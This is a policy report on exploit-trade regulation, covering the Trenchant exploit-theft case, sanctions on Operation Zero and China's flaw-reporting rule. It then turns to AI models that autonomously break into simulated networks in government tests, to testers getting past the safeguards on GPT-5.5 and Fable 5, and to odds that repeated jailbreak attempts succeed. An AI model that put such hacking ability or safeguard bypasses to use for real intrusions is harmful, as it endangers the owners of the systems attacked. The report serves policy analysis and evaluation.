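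The former general manager of a US defence contractor pleaded guilty in October 2025, and on 24 February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison. She also ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, his house and a collection of watches and jewellery, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

The government put Trenchant's loss at $35 million, but that figure seems to come from Williams's own estimate, during an FBI interview, of what two of the eight tools were worth. In May 2026 the court ordered him to pay the companies $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million, much less than prosecutors had sought. Nobody has published an estimate of the harm to people whose devices the buyers attacked.

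L3Harris may have lost other tools too. In March 2026, *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reported that the company had probably built Coruna, an iPhone hacking kit that Russian spies and Chinese criminals had used. How the kit leaked remains unclear, according to Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built ‘Coruna’ iPhone Hacking Toolkit*, so the leak can't yet be attributed to Williams's sales.

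### Why prosecutors charged theft of trade secrets

Prosecutors charged Williams, who sent American hacking tools to Russia, with two counts of stealing trade secrets rather than with an export crime or espionage. The Justice Department didn't explain the choice in its announcement, but there are several plausible legal reasons for it.

To prove trade secret theft, prosecutors must show that the information was valuable because it was secret, that its owner took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the defendant took it knowing this would hurt the owner. The isolated network and the broker's contracts were good evidence of all three. Each count carries a maximum of ten years, so the two counts allowed a sentence of up to twenty years.

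An export charge would have raised the question of exactly what Williams had exported. The Wassenaar entries mostly do not cover finished exploits. Some of the tools might have been munitions under the State Department's rules, or might have needed a licence simply because they went to Russia, but either argument could have required prosecutors to describe secret tools in detail. The theft charge required less detail, though the judge still closed part of the sentencing hearing.

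Espionage would have been even harder to prove. Williams's lawyer said that the tools were unclassified "commercial products", that Operation Zero also had private customers, and that prosecutors had no evidence he intended the Russian government to get them. These arguments did little to counter a theft charge, because Trenchant owned the code regardless of who ended up with it.

The trade-secret charge worked because Williams stole the exploits from Trenchant. If he had found the same flaws at home in his spare time and sold them to the same broker, Trenchant might have had no trade secret to lose, and prosecutors would have had to rely on export law. The case therefore does more to protect contractors' exploits than to restrict the exploit trade. Uren doubts that governments want to restrict that trade much. He argues that agencies such as the FBI cannot build all the exploits they need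 and that the NSA won't share its own, so he expects stricter checks on contractors' staff instead of limits on the contractors.

### The sanctions on Operation Zero

On the day of the sentencing, the Treasury and the State Department used two separate powers to sanction Operation Zero, whose legal name is Matrix LLC, and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk.

The Treasury acted under Executive Order 13694, which allows sanctions for malicious cyber activity. It also sanctioned Zelenyuk's assistant, a company Zelenyuk controlled in the United Arab Emirates, a second broker called Advance Security Solutions and that broker's operator. The sanctions also covered Oleg Kucherov, a suspected member of the Trickbot gang, which had attacked American hospitals with ransomware. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* quotes a Treasury statement that Operation Zero had resold the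 stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user".

The State Department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act for the first time since it became law in January 2023. The act applies to foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. It can cover a broker that buys stolen code even if the broker played no part in the theft. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the president must impose at least five of twelve possible penalties on a company. The department froze the companies' property, blocked banking and foreign-exchange transactions, and prohibited large American loans and investment. The Entity List was also an option, but the department did not use it, perhaps because a broker needs little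 from American exporters.

Zelenyuk is unlikely to have had much money in American banks. The US Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) says that he probably set up the Emirati company partly to get around existing sanctions on Russian bank accounts, and he was already paying Williams in cryptocurrency. The sanctions matter more to his suppliers, because an American who sells Operation Zero an exploit now breaks the law even if the exploit is entirely the seller's own work and is on no control list. The sanctions therefore cover many of the sales that a theft charge cannot, but only sales to brokers the government has named.

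### China's reporting rule

Western governments have mostly tried to control where exploits go, whereas China regulates an earlier stage, when someone first learns of a flaw. Rules in force since September 2021 require companies to report flaws in the network products they make to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them, whether or not a patch exists. The term "network products" covers most software and hardware.

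The deadline applies to product makers, while the rules only encourage independent researchers to report flaws to the ministry. But the rules restrict what else researchers can do. They generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has fixed it, and they may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai can therefore report an iPhone flaw to Apple, but can't legally sell it to a broker in Dubai or discuss it privately with a colleague in Berlin. The ban on sharing details abroad resembles the restriction that Western researchers feared from the 2013 Wassenaar text, but lacks the exemptions they later won.

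The government soon showed that it expected more than the text required. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used free program, and reported it to the program's volunteer maintainers. Alibaba had not made the program, so the 48-hour deadline did not clearly apply. The ministry still suspended its cybersecurity partnership with the company for six months because Alibaba had not told officials promptly.

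The rule can help defenders by forcing companies to admit to flaws and letting officials warn hospitals or power stations. It also gives the state a free supply of unpatched flaws. A 2023 Atlantic Council study traced how the ministry shares reports with bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The American process for deciding whether to disclose flaws covers only those the government has found or acquired itself, so it doesn't entitle the NSA to everything researchers report to Microsoft.

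Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably explained why Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. The timing fits, but the hackers had been growing more capable for years, and no public evidence links a particular attack to a report made under the rule. Many companies patch quickly, which leaves the state little time to use what it learns, so it benefits most from flaws that take months to fix.

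Russia may also start requiring researchers to report every flaw to the FSB, its domestic security service. According to Uren, lawmakers were discussing such a bill in October 2025. If it passed, the Russian state would get for free some of the flaws it now has to buy from brokers like Operation Zero.

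## AI models that find and exploit flaws, and voluntary limits on their release, 2025 to 2026

Spyware firms and exploit brokers depended on a small number of people who could find flaws and write working exploits. By 2026 AI models could do much of this work, some of it within hours. These were general-purpose models that could also write letters and ordinary software. The companies that built them set most of the early limits on who could use them.

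### What the models can do

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a tester hides a piece of text in a deliberately flawed system and the model has to break in and read it. No model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025. A year later, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's new model succeeded 73% of the time at that level.

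Each of these exercises tests one skill, whereas an attack on a company involves many machines and dozens of steps. The institute therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In one called The Last Ones, an attacker who already has access to a small company's network needs 32 steps to take it over completely. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, though it averaged 22 across its attempts. The next best model averaged 16.

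| Results published | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower (industrial equipment) | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 that finished |
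| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The institute also estimates how fast this ability is growing. It takes a set of shorter tasks, times human experts on some of them and guesses the rest, and calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, the answer was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute thought this length was doubling every eight months, so that it would nearly triple in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means multiplying by almost six in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

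They beat them by so much that the test is no longer much use for models this strong. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Experts had also timed very few of those long tasks. On the other hand, the institute allowed each model only 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task, and models do better with more. It allowed 100 million on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when the tokens ran out.

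The Last Ones imitates a badly defended company, so success there is weak evidence that a model could attack a well-defended one. Zero Energy is a harder test. The AI Security Institute spent five months building it with a security firm, SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many of the usual recommendations for defence. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers left no deliberate way in, unlike in The Last Ones.

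GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, still got in every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The model formed and tested theories about the network and built or repaired its own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate the model's cyber ability "Critical".

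The institute tested the model with its safeguards against cyber misuse switched off and no security team watching for intruders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. A company whose staff notice odd behaviour and disconnect machines would be a harder target. But at $168 a run, an attacker could afford failed attempts against many companies.

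*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing firm Irregular, reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed in widely used programs and mobile devices, including one in a common database system. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the people who can fix them.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts how some people argued that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 was just as good on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a fair objection to treating Mythos as unique, but not a reason to doubt its ability. The December results further weaken the charge of exaggeration.

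### More flaws than people can fix

Defenders can use these models first, but they then have to repair what the models find. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the slow part of improving security used to be finding flaws and is now checking, reporting and patching them. In November the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the volunteers and companies behind the Linux kernel had patched more than a thousand in a month.

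Repairing a flaw can also be risky, as the PHP flaws of October 2026 show. PHP is a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Security researchers who audited it with OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws, and PHP's developers issued emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would work out the flaws before website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites.

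By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported large-scale attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The outcome was fairly good, and it is hard to see how stricter limits on the models would have improved it. The flaws were already in PHP, and if a criminal had run the same audit first, website owners would have had no warning and no fix to install. The danger came in the days between the leak and the installation of the patch, and AI probably makes those days more dangerous because it can help an attacker work out an exploit from a patch.

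Criminals are using AI in their attacks. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers exploiting old, familiar weaknesses by combining software built for authorised security testing with cheap open-weight models, or with hosted models accessed through illegal resellers. AI had made these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC did not think the tools gave a typical attacker any new ability.

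### The 2025 entry for model weights

The American government had already tried to put AI models on the control list. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created entry 4E091 for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has a model's weights, its architecture and enough computing power can run it.

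The entry covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations (individual calculations). A common rule of thumb for estimating this figure is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training text, then by six. By this estimate, training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes just over 10^26 operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, with an exception for companies from the United States and close allies.

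The entry did not cover published weights, which anyone could download. It also excluded unpublished models less powerful than the best published ones, since refusing to export a model is pointless if foreigners can download a better one. As with other information, a developer could have needed a licence to send its weights privately to a foreign company, but would not have needed one to publish them.

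The count of training operations was easy to check, and a developer could calculate it before training began, but it is a rough guide to hacking ability. The newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones twice as often as the first version the institute tested, and the models also improve when a user pays for more tokens. The count does not measure how long a model will later be allowed to work on a target.

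The entry also covered only copies of the weights. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and lets customers use the model over the internet sends them the model's answers, not its weights. The rule would have made it harder for a company to place Mythos's weights in a foreign data centre, but would have done little to limit who could use the model.

This approach was never tested. In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The rule remained in the regulations until the November 2026 rule on advanced chips formally rescinded it. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted there that it had never enforced the earlier rule.

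### Release to vetted users

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It decided not to sell the model to the public. Instead it started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners.

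Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers to delay wider access and give defenders time to strengthen their security. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, expected other models to reach the same level before long and thought the software industry needed time to prepare. Supporters of the old encryption controls had also defended delay, but they wanted to keep foreigners' security weak for longer.

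At first, the partners had to keep their findings confidential. This was awkward because many companies use the same software components, and a partner that found a flaw in one would want to warn the other companies using it. In May, Anthropic changed the terms to let partners publish their findings, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

On 2 June the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each had to meet its security requirements. The requirements make sense, since a thief who broke into a careless partner could use the model too. But they also tend to favour organisations that are already good at security. A small hospital with old computers and no security staff is less likely to qualify, though it has more to gain from help. Independent researchers are in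 a similar position. The researcher in Boston who found the flaw in the mail program has no company to apply for her. If a partner finds a flaw in software she maintains in her spare time, she has to check the report and write the patch without the model that found it.

About 200 organisations is still a small share of those that write important software. The others can benefit if a partner examines a product they use, but they can't choose which products partners examine first.

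The head start was also short, because one company can delay the spread of an ability only until another releases it. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, the AI Security Institute said GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, which it later revised to 3. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 to the public, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* pointed out. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders were losing their promised advantage faster than expected.

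OpenAI offered a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted security specialists and gave the ordinary version safeguards meant to block harmful requests. A penetration tester and a criminal may make the same request, so the company tries to establish who is asking. A model provider can also see what customers do with the model after the sale and close their accounts, whereas an exporter of ordinary software usually can't take back a program it has shipped.

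The safeguards on public models are improving but can still fail. The AI Security Institute's testers bypassed the safeguards on GPT-5.5. OpenAI updated them, but the institute could not confirm how well the final version worked. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company's later Astra model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a test using prompts designed to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

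That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made twenty attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse a similar one. Repeated attempts also give the company more chances to detect misuse, so monitoring matters as much as refusals. OpenAI says it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk and examines more of their activity. Someone who buys access from an illegal reseller may be hard to identify this way, because the account belongs to somebody else.

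### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities within 60 days and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The order classifies models by what they can do, while the 2025 rule used the amount of computing that went into them.

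Agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement under which a developer can ask whether a model it is working on will be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom it chooses in collaboration with officials. This period therefore comes before even a limited release like Project Glasswing. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

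The NSA has an interest in early access because it looks for flaws to use as well as flaws to fix, and it could search for both while few others have the model. The order says that confidentiality and limits on use should protect the developer, but it does not say what the agency should do with flaws it finds in other companies' software. Those flaws would presumably go through the government's existing process for deciding which ones to disclose.

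Other parts of the order address the shortage of people to fix flaws. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure, which would coordinate searches for flaws, check the results and decide which patches were most urgent. Anthropic's first list had left out organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order told the Department of Homeland Security to help them get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

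To reassure developers, the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only that section, so officials keep the powers they hold under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to require licences for two Anthropic models. The order also says that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not sue based on the clause alone.

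The order is voluntary and sets no penalty, but developers may still find it hard to refuse. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that developers who stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to federal security resources. Ropes & Gray, in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order voluntary in form but thinks it creates a substantial system for reviewing models before release.

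Outsiders have found the framework difficult to judge. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that it was still secret in September. There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them, but these reasons apply much less to the rules on who takes part and what happens if a developer refuses.

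By 13 October the framework had still not been published, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system. Conner asked which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. It evidently did not rule out all such sharing, because Britain's AI Security Institute spent four days in November testing GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it.

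### Anthropic's pause in November

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the release of new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved, and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. No particular incident had led to the decision.

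The pause is broader than Project Glasswing in that it covers every new frontier model Anthropic makes. Anthropic can still give a new model to selected customers, and the pause does not withdraw models already on sale. Amodei tied its end to better filters, so how long it lasts depends on Anthropic's own judgment of those filters. Customers who don't want to wait can buy from another company. OpenAI had put GPT-6.2 Astra, which is rated "Critical" for cyber ability, on general sale about two weeks earlier with its safeguards switched on.

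## The June 2026 licence order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had decided for itself who could use Mythos Preview, but for 18 days the government took over that decision for the company's next two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, described this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Officials had written the rules for things that people send or hand to others, but Anthropic's customers only send questions and receive answers.

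### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing could use it, while Fable 5 was the public version. As Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation and block requests that look like dangerous hacking. The company set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would probably still reach nothing dangerous.

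The government knew about the launch in advance. A source close to Anthropic said officials had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials too. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

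Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5.21 p.m. It was an is-informed letter, so it took effect immediately. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main sentence, which required a licence for any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is not an American citizen or permanent resident. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to give access to a French engineer in Boston, to its own foreign employees and, apparently, to an American on a trip to Paris.

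Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The civil maximum applies to each violation, so if Commerce had counted each foreign customer as a separate violation, Anthropic could have faced about $374 million in fines for a thousand customers.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, since an internet address shows only roughly where a customer is. By about 10 p.m. the company had cut off everybody, including Americans in the United States, whom the order did not cover.

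Talks continued almost daily. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that on 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 from the order for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He could change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. That makes sense if the worry was who would use the models, because officials could vet a list of organisations but not millions of customers.

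Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic that Lutnick recorded in return: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, a law firm whose client sued over the order, objects that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

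Anthropic said that, as its part of the bargain, it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked ordinary coding requests more often, and an older model would answer those instead. Anthropic also promised officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, and quick warning of serious bypasses. It offered staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard.

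Fable 5 returned to customers around the world on 1 July. When the order ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over giving Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. It no longer needed a licence for this, but the government still had informal influence.

### Two accounts of the cause

Both sides accept that a tester got past Fable 5's safeguards to some extent, but they disagree about how serious this was and how Anthropic responded.

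David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and still co-chair of the president's science council, gave the government's version on 13 June. He said a trusted partner had found a way through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full cyber abilities of Mythos. By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. The administration then issued the order "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A senior official was harsher, blaming Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

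In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had turned up only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who had advised the American delegation at Wassenaar, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

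The published evidence favours Anthropic's side of the argument about the bypass itself. But nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which also gave Moussouris the report, and Lutnick's letter contained no technical details to compare with Anthropic's account.

The officials also had some reason to be nervous. Anthropic had said in April that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general sale, and two months later it was selling a version of a stronger model to the public. If one person could get a little way past the safeguards, someone else might get further. Anthropic answers that it had planned for small failures, and that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It has since started drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging how serious a bypass is. Ratings would depend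 on how much the bypass lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily others could learn the method.

Officials may also have worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The White House suspected this, according to a report by the news site Semafor cited by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic said nobody had raised the suspicion in the conversations about Fable 5.

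Some people suspected that the export order was retaliation against Anthropic. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) recounts that the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, but Sacks denied any connection to the dispute. The dispute may have made it harder for the two sides to trust each other that Friday, but retaliation alone doesn't explain why the government lifted the order within three weeks, or why it also got OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first.

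### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on one of the export regulations and on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. This power was useful because neither model was on a control list. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before.

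Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether he had followed the conditions Congress set in section 4817(b)(2)(B). They describe this provision as requiring consultation between agencies and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology as an emerging one (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). If they are right, Commerce must complete this slow first step before it can quickly impose an interim control. Commerce had announced no such step for Fable 5.

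The second provision, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), is an end-use control. It lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave some factual basis for fearing such diversion, since the models were reportedly good at attacking computers. But Lutnick's order covered foreigners everywhere, which the firm calls "without precedent" for a power tied to particular countries.

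The word "diversion" gives Commerce's position some support, because a customer in Toronto could pass on what he learned to an intelligence officer in Beijing. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost anything useful to a spy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick never explained which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

Commerce also had to show that the models were something it could control. It had previously tried to control model weights, but Mayer Brown says it had never treated a whole model as controlled technology. The 2018 act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick didn't identify that item. The EAR's definition mentions "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, long before AI models like Fable 5 existed.

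### What a foreign user receives

Even if Fable 5 is controlled technology, Anthropic needs a licence only to export it. Customers get answers but never see the weights, architecture or source code. For a foreigner inside the United States, the deemed-export rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, Commerce explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. The Harvard analysis therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a conversation with a model as a release.

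Commerce had also given companies advice that pointed the other way, in three opinions on cloud computing:

- In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) considered companies that let customers store data and run programs on the companies' computers. It decided that providing this computing capacity was not subject to the EAR.
- In 2011 it considered the foreign technicians who look after such systems. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) reported that their employers needed no deemed-export licences for them.
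- In November 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) answered a question about online shops whose customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it. DeButts (2014), a lawyer, summarised the result: letting someone use controlled software on a server does not export the software to that person.

Fable 5's customers use it in much the same way. Companies had relied on the bureau's opinions for years, and Mayer Brown found them still on its website after the order. An agency can usually change its advice, but Lutnick seems to have assumed, without arguing, that he already had authority over remote access. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to give Commerce that authority, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked it.

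The government's best reply is that an AI model, unlike other cloud software such as an online spreadsheet, can give a customer information he didn't already have. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Since 2022 the American control list has included technology for developing intrusion software, so a researcher in Boston may need a licence to explain privately to a foreigner how to build an exploit. It is reasonable to ask why a company should be free to sell the foreigner the same explanation, generated by a model, without one.

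But this theory supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. It would cover answers about exploits but not recipes or translated letters, perhaps with the usual exemption for users reporting a flaw to the people who could fix it. The Harvard analysis points out that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. A ban on answers nobody has requested yet also looks like a control on potential access, and Commerce said in 2016 that potential access was not a release.

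A further argument relies on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this to its models. If enough answers let a rival copy much of what a model can do, giving access to the model may amount to giving away the technology.

The Harvard analysis responds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct a program's source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distilling a model shouldn't make a conversation with it a release. The comparison is weaker for customers abroad than for foreigners in the United States, because sending controlled object code abroad is still an export, but customers abroad don't receive Fable 5's object code either. Distillation also takes a great many questions, so it would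 be a reason to restrict customers who ask them in bulk, not a lawyer who wants a contract checked.

Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might have wanted to control. They would affect people very differently:

| What the government treats as the export | Foreign customers | Anthropic's foreign staff |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | No licence, since the weights stay on Anthropic's servers | Licence for those who work with the weights |
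| Certain dangerous answers | Licence for those answers only | Licence for those answers only |
| Any use of the model | Licence for everything | Licence for everything |

Rozenshtein called the government's authority "plausible" and the Harvard analysis found it "novel and uncertain", but their views are closer than those words suggest. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to guess which powers Lutnick had used. He was also comparing the order with the government's earlier attempt to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which he thought legally dubious. He thought export law clearly covered the weights and arguably covered some answers, but he too found it "far from clear" that using a model remotely was an export. A blanket ban would also need to be justified on the grounds that Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was disputed.

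The published text showed that Lutnick had chosen the broadest option in the table. His legal position was fairly strong against a foreign engineer at Anthropic who handled the weights, but weak against the ordinary foreign customers he was worried about. The reason, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that possession of the model stays in the United States and only access to its capabilities crosses the border.

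Commerce could have chosen a narrower method. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary entry on the control list, with published technical thresholds that every developer could check its models against. OpenAI and Google would then also have known whether the controls covered their models, although the entry would not have settled whether access to a model is an export.

### Published software, informational materials and speech

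The Harvard analysis suggests that Anthropic might be able to rely on the published-information exclusion, since Fable 5 was available to the public. But customers could not copy the model or pass it on, and Anthropic can't easily claim to have published it while insisting that customers never receive it.

The Treasury can also impose sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. This power is in some ways broader than export law, and the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud services. But the Berman Amendment stops the government from using the act to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. A company that sued over the order argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials too.

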